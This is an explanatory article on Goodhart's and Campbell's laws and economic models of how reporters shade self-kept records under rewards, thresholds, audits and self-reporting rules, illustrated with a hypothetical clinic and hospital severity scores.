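# How records change when they are used to reward or punish the people who report them

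## What happens to a record once it decides something

People and organisations keep records about themselves. Hospitals code their patients' diagnoses, schools test their own pupils, factories report their chimney emissions, and AI developers count the computation used to train a model. Many of these records begin as working notes. Once a payment, penalty, licence or membership depends on a record, the person or organisation that produces it (the reporter) has a reason to change it, and the record can change even when what it describes does not. Economists and social scientists have written about this since at least the 1950s, under names that include Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, gaming and, in health care, upcoding.

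### A clinic and a fine

A hypothetical clinic performs 1,000 small operations a year. A nurse keeps a tally of wounds that become infected within 30 days, and when it rises, the staff look for the cause. One year the tally is 40, which is correct. Then the health authority begins to charge the clinic £1,000 for every infection in the tally. The next year the tally is 30, which saves the clinic £10,000 compared with a tally of 40.

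The authority hoped for a real improvement, with staff sterilising their instruments more carefully and ten fewer patients falling ill. The clinic could report the same drop through padding, which means changing real behaviour only to move the figure. It might put every patient on antibiotics for exactly 30 days, so that ten infections break out in the fifth week instead of the second. The tally would still be accurate, because it only ever covered 30 days, but it would no longer be a good guide to how many patients fall ill.

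Relabelling needs no change in treatment. Some wounds are red and weeping but not clearly infected, so a doctor can defend either "infection" or "irritation" in the notes. The doctors wrote "infection" before the fine and now write "irritation". With selective recording, the nurse stops telephoning patients after they go home, so she never learns of ten infections. In a false entry, she writes "healed" for ten wounds she knows are infected.

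| Response | What the clinic does | Patients with an infection | Infections in the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Sterilises instruments better | 30 | 30 |
| Padding | Delays infections past day 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Relabelling | Writes "irritation" for doubtful wounds | 40 | 30 |
| Selective recording | Stops following patients home | 40 | 30 |
| False entry | Writes "healed" for infected wounds | 40 | 30 |

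A little notation shows how little the authority learns from the tally. Let T be the true quantity (the number of patients whose operation leaves them with an infection), R the recorded figure, and G = R − T the reporting gap. Then any change in the record is the sum of two other changes:

ΔR = ΔT + ΔG

The authority observes ΔR = −10. This fits ΔT = −10 with no change in the gap, ΔT = 0 with ΔG = −10, or ΔT = +5 with ΔG = −15. In the last case, more patients fall ill and the clinic pays less. A constant gap doesn't affect the comparison. If the nurse has always missed six infections a year and still misses six, the fall of ten is real. The comparison becomes unreliable when the gap changes with the stakes, meaning whatever the reporter gains or loses because of the record. Hood and Piotrowska make the same point about government accounts in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending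 Numbers*. Once officials have an incentive to over-report or under-report a category of spending, any later change in the reported total mixes a change in spending with a change in reporting.

In practice, reporters mix these responses. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, summarises Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on English emergency departments, which had to deal with patients within four hours. Some hospitals padded their results by drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations elsewhere during the measurement period. Some chose when measurement started by keeping patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. Others put trolleys in hallways and redesignated them as beds.

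The line between relabelling and a false entry matters in law but is often hard to draw in practice. Hood and Piotrowska compare it to the line between tax avoidance and tax evasion. They attribute the leeway to spending categories being written in ordinary language, which has vague boundaries, so someone has to judge whether each case falls inside a category. They also retell a Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that met its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. In the terms used for the clinic, this is padding, because the reported weight was true but no longer reflected the output of useful nails.

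### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Most discussion of the subject draws on three short statements from the last quarter of the twentieth century. They make different claims, though writers often treat them as one.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the relationship between money holdings, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank had asked him whether the amount of money people hold follows predictably from the other two, and his 1970 results suggested that it did. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would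 let it steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971. The relationship broke down in 1972 and 1973, when the broad measure of money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for.

Goodhart blames much of the failure on the change of regime. Once banks were free to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. His claim concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can fail even if nobody misreports either of them. He describes the original remark as a "jocular footnote", though it resembles the Lucas critique, a serious argument that relationships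 estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy because people adapt to it. He was not arguing against targets in general, and *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a man in his job could hardly have done so. But the meaning soon drifted. By 1986 The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* was crediting him with the idea that a statistic is accurate when people use it to observe but false when they use it to control, which is much closer to the example of the clinic.

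The American psychologist Donald Campbell described two effects of basing decisions on records in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these laws, in the plural, and the first concerns the figure while the second concerns the activity behind it. At the clinic, writing "irritation" in the notes corrupts only the figure, but when the nurse stops telephoning patients, the clinic also gives worse care.

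Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. He explained that jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. He also wrote that when superiors judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, officers could raise that share by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crimes. In some places, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed.

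The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the inspection of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was condensing a line from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper second-class degree, the second-highest grade at British universities. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade separates one student from another, and this can happen even when the marking is honest. In *Missing the target*, a letter to a newspaper, Strathern added that indicators "themselves generate activities" because institutions put resources into performing well on them, which is a fair description of padding.

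Strathern's sentence is the easiest to remember but the least useful for prediction, because it doesn't specify how much a measure worsens, how quickly, or whether some measures stay reliable. Campbell considered the census and the American cost-of-living index relatively immune, and he urged researchers to study how such institutions protect themselves.

### Imperfect proxies and lucky winners

A figure can mislead for reasons unrelated to reward or punishment, and two of these are easy to confuse with the clinic's problem.

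Sometimes the figure was a poor measure from the start. A count of infected wounds leaves out nerve damage and wrong doses, and did so before anyone considered a fine. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of school grades, which correlate with success at college. A pupil can raise them by choosing easier classes, but that won't help the pupil at college. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes regularities that turn out to be spurious from those covered by Goodhart's law, which were genuine but depended on the institutions of their time.

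The other comes from selecting extreme values. Suppose that 200 clinics are equally safe and average 40 infections a year. By luck, about two-thirds of their tallies will fall between 34 and 46, and the ten lowest will average about 27 or 28. If the authority gives those ten a prize, their average next year will be back near 40, even though every tally was correct and no clinic did anything differently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the metric as the goal plus random noise, and observe that selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. They call this effect regressional and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. If true values are normally distributed across clinics with variance v, and chance adds normally distributed noise with variance e, then a clinic whose figure is a distance d from the average has an expected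 true value only d × v/(v + e) from the average. When the clinics are equally safe, v is zero, so the expected true value is the average itself.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from adversarial failures, which other people's behaviour causes. In the adversarial failure most like the clinic example, a regulator attaches an incentive to a metric, so the agent pursues the metric in addition to its original goal. The agent then looks for something else that moves the metric, which the regulator had ignored because it had never varied. At the clinic, this might be how often the nurse telephones patients. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern the cobra effect, after a story they doubt is true, in which the British in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

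Timing helps distinguish these explanations. An imperfect proxy was already imperfect before rewards or penalties were attached to it. Luck helps put some clinics among the winners, and that advantage disappears when they are measured again, but luck doesn't change the average of all 200 clinics. If that average drops in the year the fine begins, the clinics have probably responded to the fine, though the drop doesn't show which of the five responses they chose.

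### Which way the figure moves

The direction of the change is fairly easy to predict, since rewards push reported figures up and penalties push them down. Hood and Piotrowska expect officials to over-report spending in desirable categories, such as budgets the government has promised to protect, and to under-report it in undesirable ones, such as administration. If the authority paid the clinic for each infection it treated, instead of fining it, the clinic would record the doubtful wounds as infections again. The size of the change is harder to predict. It depends on the size of the stakes, the chance of a check, and how easily the particular reporter can move its figure without changing the true quantity (its gaming ability). Formal models try to combine these factors.

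Thresholds change the reported figures in a more distinctive way. Suppose the authority charges nothing up to 35 infections and a flat £20,000 above that. A clinic heading for 37 can avoid the whole charge by reporting two fewer. A clinic heading for 60 would have to report 25 fewer, and one heading for 25 has nothing to gain. Across many clinics, the reported figures should then cluster at 34 and 35, which economists call bunching, and unusually few should fall just above 35.

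Exclusion works differently. Suppose the authority strikes off any clinic that finds a certain drug-resistant bacterium in its patients. One case is enough to exclude the clinic, and further cases make no difference, so the safest course for a worried manager is not to test. The authority then receives no figure from the clinic and may assume that its patients are healthy.

None of these patterns proves dishonesty, because honest effort often produces the same ones. A fine is meant to reduce infections, and a clinic heading for 37 infections may reach 35 because its staff wash their hands more often. Higher figures under a reward can even be more accurate than the old ones. A hospital that starts to earn money for each recorded diagnosis may begin to record real illnesses that its doctors used to leave out, which narrows the reporting gap.

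### Finding the true quantity

To draw a conclusion from a change in a figure, someone has to estimate T, or at least ΔT, without relying on the reporter. The most direct way is an independent measurement by someone with no stake in the result. The authority could send its own nurse to examine a random sample of patients ten days after their operations. She would find the wounds that the clinic had relabelled, overlooked or lied about. But an independent measurement can miss some of the same things as the figure it checks. The nurse would not detect the padding on day ten, because the antibiotics are still working then, so she would have to come back in the sixth week.

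Reports from third parties who deal with the reporter are often cheaper. A pharmacy's sales of antibiotics or a neighbouring hospital's admissions would reveal much of what the clinic hid in its tally, provided neither the pharmacy nor the hospital had a reason to help the clinic. Sometimes no such record exists. Campbell noted that unrecorded complaints to the police were hard to check because the police kept the only record.

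Where nobody can observe T directly, researchers look for a comparison in which T stays the same. They may follow similar patients under two payment rules, since changing insurer does not make a patient sicker. Any difference that remains after allowing for who chose which insurer reflects recording or the care that each rule encourages. Researchers may also run an experiment that randomly assigns who is rewarded or punished for what they report. In a laboratory, they can set T themselves or at least know its distribution, as with the roll of a die, but the setting is very different from a clinic.

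Looking for statistical traces such as bunching is inexpensive because the reported figures are the only data needed, but researchers must assume how those figures would have looked without the threshold. They can also survey the people who report. A nurse can explain which of the five responses her clinic used and why, which an outside count can't reveal, though she has reason to be less forthcoming about false entries than about the telephone calls she no longer makes.

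## Models of how far a reporter shades a report

Economists model this behaviour by assuming that a reporter weighs the benefits of a better figure against the drawbacks of producing it, such as hours spent rewording notes, a consultant's fee, an uneasy conscience or the chance of being caught. They then work out how far each reporter will shade its report and how much a decision-maker can still learn from it. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, present a model that suits self-kept records well, although their examples are search engines, credit scores and school tests. They describe the model as deliberately stylised, meant to make a qualitative point rather than capture the details of any one case.

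### From the payoff to the report

Suppose a health authority pays hospitals more for treating sicker patients, and relies on each hospital's own severity score. Let η (eta) be the true quantity, the score an honest coder would record, and x the score the hospital reports. The authority pays

y = βx + β₀

where β is how strongly the payment depends on the record and β₀ is a fixed amount. The hospital wants the largest payment it can get after subtracting the cost of shading:

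y − (x − η)²/(2mγ)

The cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, and doubling it quadruples the cost. Here m is how manipulable the record is for everyone, and γ (gamma) is this hospital's gaming ability. A hospital with a high γ, such as one with an experienced coding department, can add points at little cost.

To find the best report, compare the gain and the cost of a little more exaggeration. Each extra point brings in β. It costs (x − η)/(mγ), which is the derivative of the cost term. The hospital keeps adding points until the two are equal, so β = (x − η)/(mγ), and therefore

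x = η + mβγ

In the notation used for the clinic, the reporting gap G is mβγ. The gap is zero when nothing depends on the record and grows in proportion to β. It doesn't depend on η, so two hospitals with the same gaming ability exaggerate by the same number of points, even if one has sicker patients.

Frankel and Kartik derive the same equation when γ stands for how much a reporter wants the reward, rather than for a skill, and m stands for stakes common to everyone. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), which uses insurance plans as an example, multiplies each plan's cost of manipulation by a "gaming deterrence" parameter, roughly the inverse of γ. Plans with the lowest values of this parameter are the most willing to game.

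### Equal and unequal inflation

If two hospitals have true scores of 50 and 54, both have a gaming ability of 2, and mβ equals 4, each adds 8 points and they report 58 and 62. An authority that knows each hospital added 8 points subtracts them and recovers both true scores.

If the first hospital has a gaming ability of 3 and the second 1, they add 12 and 4 points, and report 62 and 58. The average exaggeration is still 8, but subtracting it gives 54 and 50, which reverses their true scores. The authority can't tell from the reports whether a high score comes from sick patients or from a good coding department.

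Charles Goodhart later worked on the case where a correction succeeds. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a prediction model to honest historical data and then publishes it. The next group of people can see which figures raise their prediction, and they manipulate those figures. The cost of manipulation is the same for everyone, and the statistician knows it.

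The right correction depends on how the cost of exaggerating is determined. If it depends on the number of points added, everyone adds the same number, and the statistician only has to lower the constant in the formula. With a quadratic cost of ca²/2 for adding a points, each person adds β/c points to a figure with weight β. This raises every prediction by β²/c, so the constant should fall by that amount. If the cost depends on the percentage added, people with larger true figures add more points, so the statistician has to reduce the weight instead. Suppose the honest data gave a weight of 1, and people facing a weight of 0.8 would overstate by 25%. Then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the lower weight restores the original predictions. A payer that scales down every insurer's scores by the same percentage is relying on this kind of reasoning.

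The corrected predictions are as accurate as they would have been with honest reports, yet everyone still spends resources on manipulation. A reporter who stopped alone would be worse off, because the formula now corrects for exaggeration in every report and would mark down an honest one too. Hennessy and Goodhart describe the result as an inefficient equilibrium in which manipulation is wasteful and futile. In their model, a statistician who cares only about accuracy also tends to choose larger weights than a planner who takes into account the resources reporters spend on manipulation.

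### How much weight the record should carry

When gaming abilities differ and the authority can't observe them, no constant or percentage puts every report right. The authority can still choose β. Suppose it wants each payment y to match the true score η, and judges a rule by its expected squared error, the average of (y − η)². Putting the hospital's report into the payment rule gives

y − η = −(1 − β)η + mβ²γ + β₀

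The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between hospitals. The second is the exaggeration that ends up in the payment. It contains β squared because a higher weight makes hospitals exaggerate more and also increases how much each exaggerated point adds to the payment.

Now let m equal 1, let η and γ each have a variance of 1 with no correlation between them, and let the authority set β₀ so that the errors average zero. The expected squared error is then

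(1 − β)² + β⁴

If the authority ignores the record, β is 0, every hospital gets the same payment, and the error is 1. Suppose it then studies old scores from when nothing depended on them. Those scores equal the true ones, so the obvious rule is to take reports at face value, with β = 1. Once hospitals respond, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the error is 1, the same as when the authority ignored the record. This assumes that the authority subtracts the average exaggeration. If it doesn't, the error is 1 plus the square of the average gaming ability.

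A more careful authority would gather the new reports, check some of them against the truth and estimate a new weight by regression. When hospitals have reported under a weight of β, the regression gives 1/(1 + β²), which is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the reports, which gaming has increased. Starting from 1, the authority would move to 0.5. Hospitals would then exaggerate less, and the next regression would give 0.8, followed by 0.61, 0.73 and so on, until the weight settled near 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. Frankel and Kartik call this weight a fixed point, meaning that it is the best weight for the reports hospitals make under it.

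The authority can do slightly better if it commits in advance to the weight that minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴. That weight is about 0.59 and gives an error of about 0.29. At a weight of 0.68, the authority is already making the best use of the reports it receives, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost no error by itself. But the lower weight also makes hospitals exaggerate less, so their reports become more informative. For a small enough reduction, this gain outweighs the added error, so some reduction always helps.

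The total error has two parts. The first remains even with the best linear formula, because gaming has obscured information in the reports. The second comes from giving the reports the wrong weight.

| Rule | Weight β | Error from obscured information | Error from a badly chosen weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the record | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best committed rule | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
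| Self-consistent rule | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Take reports at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The committed rule is hard to keep. Once hospitals have filed their reports under a weight of 0.59, a regression on them gives a weight of 0.74. If the authority switched to that weight before paying anyone, its error would fall from 0.29 to 0.26, since the hospitals could no longer change their reports. But if hospitals expect the switch, they will exaggerate as much as they would under a weight of 0.74, and the error will rise to 0.37. Further rounds of adjustment bring the weight back to 0.68. To keep the benefit of commitment, the authority has to turn down an apparent improvement every year, and hospitals have to believe that it will.

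Competition makes this harder because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that use them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle on the self-consistent rule. They extend the argument to university admissions, where more competition between colleges could lead to less accurate use of test scores.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%, and most of the improvement comes from no longer taking reports at face value. The gain from commitment can be far larger when the worst reporters are also the best at gaming. In one extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, the self-consistent rule is almost as bad as ignoring the record, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

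### Higher stakes and more readers

Suppose the hospitals' budgets are cut, so that each pound of payment matters twice as much to them. This has the same effect as doubling m, and the error becomes (1 − β)² + 4β⁴. Taking reports at face value now gives an error of 4, which is four times the error from ignoring them. The self-consistent weight falls to 0.5, with an error of 0.5. The best committed weight falls to about 0.42, with an error of about 0.46. The authority should therefore rely less on the record, and it will still make larger mistakes than before.

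A wider spread of gaming ability has the same effect as a more manipulable record. A record's vulnerability depends on the correlation between η and γ and on the ratio of m times the standard deviation of γ to the standard deviation of η. It is most vulnerable when reporters are similar in η but differ widely in their ability to game. When a decision draws on several figures, Frankel and Kartik recommend reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For example, a credit score should give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to how much of the credit limit is in use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

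Frankel and Kartik's earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), studies observers who simply draw the best inference they can from what they see. As the stakes rise, reports carry more information about gaming ability and less about the true quantity. In the hospital example, with variances of 1 and no correlation, gaming ability accounts for a tenth of the variation in reports when mβ is one third, half when mβ is 1, and nine tenths when mβ is 3, at which point the severity score mainly measures coding departments.

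They also found that showing the same reports to additional observers can make them less informative for the existing observers. A hospital's doctors might use severity scores to plan staffing. If an insurer starts using the same scores to set payments, the hospital has a new reason to inflate them, and the doctors' planning gets worse.

### Reports near a threshold

Unlike a smooth payment rule, a threshold gives only reporters close to it a reason to shade, and the cost of shading determines how close they must be. Let passing the threshold be worth B, and let shading a report by d cost d²/(2k), where k reflects both how easily the record can be manipulated and how good the reporter is at gaming it. A reporter who is d short of the threshold shades the report if d²/(2k) is less than B, that is, if d is less than √(2kB).

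In the earlier example, clinics pay nothing for up to 35 infections and a flat £20,000 above that. If hiding d infections costs a clinic £800 × d², hiding five costs exactly £20,000. Clinics with 36 to 39 infections will therefore report 35, a clinic with 40 breaks even, and a clinic with 45 reports honestly and pays the fine. If the authority raises the fine to £80,000, the break-even point moves to ten hidden infections. Quadrupling the fine thus doubles the width of the band in which clinics underreport, whereas quadrupling β under the smooth payment rule would quadruple every reporter's exaggeration.

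The square root follows from assuming that each extra point of exaggeration costs more than the last. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, assume instead that each extra point costs the same. If hiding an infection always costs £4,000, a £20,000 fine still produces a band of five, but an £80,000 fine produces a band of twenty. Predicting how far bunching will spread after a penalty goes up therefore requires knowing whether the tenth case is harder to falsify than the first. It probably is for relabelling, since a doctor will run out of doubtful wounds, but it may not be for false entries typed into a spreadsheet.

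If all clinics face the same costs of hiding infections, the authority can undo the effect by moving the limit. With quadratic costs and a £20,000 fine, it could lower the limit from 35 to 30. Clinics with up to 35 infections would then find it worthwhile to hide enough to meet it, while those with 36 or more wouldn't. The right clinics would pass, but those with 31 to 35 infections would have to hide some to do so. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) has a similar set-up with test scores, where setting the pass mark below the true standard only hurts the decision-maker, so there is only reason to raise it. Moving the limit works less well when some clinics are better at hiding infections than others. A clinic with 42 infections and a skilful record-keeper might pass while one with 33 and a clumsy record-keeper is fined.

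Li and Qiu study another remedy, a lottery that makes an applicant's chance of success rise gradually with their score. Their planner has a limited number of grants, contracts or subsidised homes to hand out, and wants to choose the most deserving applicants and limit the effort applicants waste. With a sharp cut-off, one extra point can turn certain failure into certain success. Suppose a grant is worth £20,000 and each point of exaggeration costs £4,000. If the lottery raised the chance of a grant by less than 20 percentage points for each extra point, exaggerating would bring in less than it cost, so nobody would do it.

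They find that a planner choosing among many applicants does better with some randomness than with a strict ranking. When a sizeable share of applicants can win, the planner should use the lottery around the cut-off, where applicants are nearly equal and choosing the wrong one does little harm. In their model, leaving a small amount of exaggeration is never optimal, so for any group of applicants the planner should either remove the incentive to exaggerate completely or rank them strictly and accept the waste. This result again depends on the constant cost per point. With quadratic costs, a very small exaggeration has almost no cost, so even a gently rising chance of success would attract some exaggeration.

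### Effort drawn away from what nobody measures

A reporter can also raise its figure without exaggerating, by working harder on whatever the figure covers and neglecting the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills in the test. Whichever side was right, the scores could be accurate, with a reporting gap of zero.

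In the model, a teacher divides effort between tested and untested skills, and the school chooses how much to pay for each unit of measured achievement. If the test measures tested skills without error, the best rate of pay is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the school's gain from a little more effort on tested skills, and B₂ is its gain from a little more effort on untested ones. The fraction is how much effort on untested skills a teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on tested ones, and it depends on how the teacher's burden varies with both kinds of effort. An inaccurate test lowers the rate further if the teacher dislikes risk.

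Suppose an extra hour on tested skills is worth £10 to the school, an extra hour on untested skills is worth £20, and each extra tested hour displaces half an hour on untested skills. The best bonus is then £10 − £20 × 0.5, which is zero, even though the test is perfect and basic skills are worth teaching. If work on one kind of skill made the other easier to teach, a negative number would replace the 0.5 and the best bonus would be more than £10. The two sides would therefore need to find out how much untested teaching the bonus displaces, because a more accurate test wouldn't settle their dispute.

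Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger result for a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. If the owner pays any bonus for speed, the builder puts all effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The case for a fixed fee is much weaker if the builder would do nothing without one.

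Some evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force. They expect such employees to earn lower commissions than independent agents. This evidence is about how firms design contracts and doesn't show directly what salespeople neglect when commissions are high. The theory also suggests splitting the work as a remedy, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

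### Useful gaming and harmless gaming

In Frankel and Kartik's main result, all effort spent on moving the report is wasted, but in practice some of it may be useful. A pupil who crams for a test learns something, and a hospital searching its files for extra diagnoses may find patients who need treatment. If the decision-maker values this effort, the best weight goes up and may exceed the self-consistent one. It also goes up if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself, as an employer might if the skill of preparing for a test carries over to the job. With m equal to 1 and no correlation, the best weight exceeds the self-consistent one once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to match. A decision-maker who cares about the burden on reporters should choose a lower weight, below 0.59 in the hospital example.

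*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people choosing between low-cost manipulation, which may fail, and real improvement, which is reliable but costs more. In every equilibrium, those just short of the threshold manipulate. When improvement costs little, people further away improve. When its cost is moderate, some in the middle still improve, but the cost is too high for those furthest away. When it is very expensive, nobody improves. Moving the threshold changes who falls into each group but not the overall pattern, which depends on the relative cost and effectiveness of the two options. An authority that wants fewer infections might therefore achieve more by making sterilisation cheaper than by adjusting the limit.

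The 0.29 in the hospital example is the lowest error for a linear payment rule, and a more complicated rule could probably beat it. In slides for a talk, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2020), Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules can "typically" do better, but they prefer linear rules because these are simple and easier to verify and commit to. A limited scale can also destroy information, even when all hospitals are equally good at gaming. If severity scores stop at 100, many hospitals may report the maximum, and their scores no longer distinguish them. Frankel and Kartik find that a flatter rule also helps in a simple version of this case.

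An older family of models gives a more optimistic result. In signalling models that follow the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work, people can distort what others see of them without any information being lost. These models assume that raising a report is easier for reporters whose true quantity is higher. Those reporters therefore raise their reports further, the reports stay in the right order, and a decision-maker who understands the pattern can work out every true value. Reducing the weight placed on the reports would then not improve accuracy, although the reporters still waste effort.

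The two approaches disagree because Spence's reporters differ only in the true quantity, while Frankel and Kartik's also differ in their ability to game the report. In the second model, the same report can come from a sick population or a skilled coder. The models are closer when the true quantity and gaming ability are positively correlated. For example, well-prepared pupils often have better access to test coaching, so inflated scores still put most pupils in the right order. When the correlation is negative, a very high figure can be a bad sign, as when the online sellers with the worst products are also the most willing to buy fake reviews. It's impossible to tell from the reports alone which case applies, because a wide spread of figures could come from real differences or from unequal gaming.

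## Models of audits, penalties and self-disclosure

An authority that can't tell from the reports who is exaggerating can check some reports against the truth and penalise the false ones it finds. Most economic models of such checks build on Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which a fine is just another cost of doing business. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) surveys the versions economists developed for polluting firms, many of which have to report their own emissions.

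### When a truthful report pays

Suppose a false report brings the reporter a gain g. The authority audits each report with probability p, an audit always uncovers a false one, and the penalty is F. A reporter who lies gains g for certain and loses F with probability p, so the lie is worth g − pF on average. A reporter who cares only about average income will therefore tell the truth when

pF ≥ g

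If a clinic saves £10,000 by hiding ten infections and the authority audits one clinic in ten, the penalty has to be at least £100,000 to deter it, counting any money the clinic must pay back. The authority could deter it equally well by auditing one clinic in a hundred and charging £1 million, and would spend a tenth as much on audits. In simple models, the best policy is therefore to audit rarely and set the largest possible fine.

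The condition applies to each additional lie as well as to the decision to lie at all. With a flat penalty of £100,000 and an audit chance of one in ten, a clinic that could hide 15 infections would save £15,000 at an expected cost of £10,000. Once it has decided to lie, it might as well hide all its infections, because the penalty doesn't grow. A penalty of £10,000 for each hidden infection avoids this. Heyes calls the general rule the principle of marginal deterrence. Once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how steeply the penalty rises, whatever its starting level.

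### What the condition leaves out

Statutes cap many fines, courts and voters may find a huge but rare fine unfair, and no firm can pay more than it owns. If the clinic's assets come to £60,000, the authority has to audit at least one clinic in six to deter a £10,000 lie. Companies can also reduce the amount they could be made to pay by putting hazardous work in subsidiaries with few assets. Heyes cites American evidence that large corporations did this with their most hazardous activities.

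The authority also does not fully control p. An audit that misses half the false reports halves the expected penalty, and firms can pay to make audits miss more. In one of Heyes's models, firms respond to more frequent inspections by choosing plant that is harder to inspect, but respond to more thorough inspections by choosing plant that is easier to inspect. He concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the simple model implies. Firms can also hire lawyers to reduce the fine after an inspection, and a higher fine gives them more reason to do so.

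Other factors that the model omits make honesty more likely than the condition predicts. A reporter who dislikes risk will pay more than pF to avoid a gamble on losing F. A firm may lose customers when the public learns that it lied, which adds to F at no cost to the authority, although an honest report of a spill may drive customers away too. Some people dislike lying. Heyes notes that when economists estimate how much firms report and then set every enforcement variable to zero, the equations usually still predict some reporting. He also mentions the economist Bruno Frey's argument that coercion, which would include a tougher audit regime, can make people less willing to report honestly of their own accord.

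In an average year, Connecticut issued about 800 notices of pollution violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221, according to figures that Heyes takes from a 1988 paper by Winston Harrington. That is under $6 per notice, yet firms appeared to comply most of the time. Harrington explained this by arguing that regulators treat firms according to their record. A firm with a clean record gets a warning for its first violation and then moves to a group that faces the maximum fine, so it complies to get back to the lenient group. But the evidence of compliance comes partly from official rates, and regulators usually count a firm as compliant until they show otherwise.

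### The price of a confession

Many laws ask violators to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out what a confession should cost. Let r be the penalty for a violation that the violator reports, and F the penalty for one that the authority has to find. Silence costs pF on average, so a violator confesses only if

r ≤ pF

Suppose the full penalty F is 100 and the probability p of being caught is 0.1. A violator who stays silent faces an expected penalty of 10, and so will confess only if the penalty for confessing is 10 or less. The discount for confessing therefore has to be at least F(1 − p), which is 90% of the full penalty in this case. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, because a suspect whom the police have a 60% chance of convicting will accept a penalty of up to 60 for confessing.

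Such a large discount doesn't weaken deterrence at r = 10, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule faces an expected cost of 10 whether it plans to confess or keep quiet. The authority also does fewer audits. Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories break a discharge limit. Without confessions, the authority audits 100 factories at random, catches about 30 violators and collects about 3,000. With r = 10, all 300 violators confess and pay 3,000 in total, and the authority audits only 70 of the other 700 factories.

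In the model, those 70 audits find no violations, because every violator has already confessed. The authority still has to carry them out, because violators would stop confessing if it stopped auditing. Kaplow and Shavell add that if auditors sometimes make mistakes, only innocent firms pay the full penalty.

They extend the model to offences of different gravity, where a violator might confess to something less serious than what it did. Suppose a factory pays 10 if it confesses to a serious discharge and 4 if it confesses to a minor one, and the most the authority can take from anyone is 100. The authority should audit more favourable reports more often, checking 10% of the factories that report nothing, 6.25% of those that report a minor discharge and none of those that report a serious one. A factory that reports a serious discharge as minor then pays 4 and has a 6.25% chance of losing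 another 96. That comes to 10 on average, the same as it would pay for confessing to the serious discharge, so it gains nothing by understating the offence.

### When confessions save money

Processing confessions also costs money. In the factory example, confessions save 30 audits, but the authority has to collect 300 payments instead of 30. The scheme saves money only if an audit costs more than nine times as much as collecting a payment. Kaplow and Shavell use this processing cost to explain why nobody asks drivers to report their own illegal turns. Confessions also wouldn't save police time, because an officer watching a junction has to be there however many drivers confess.

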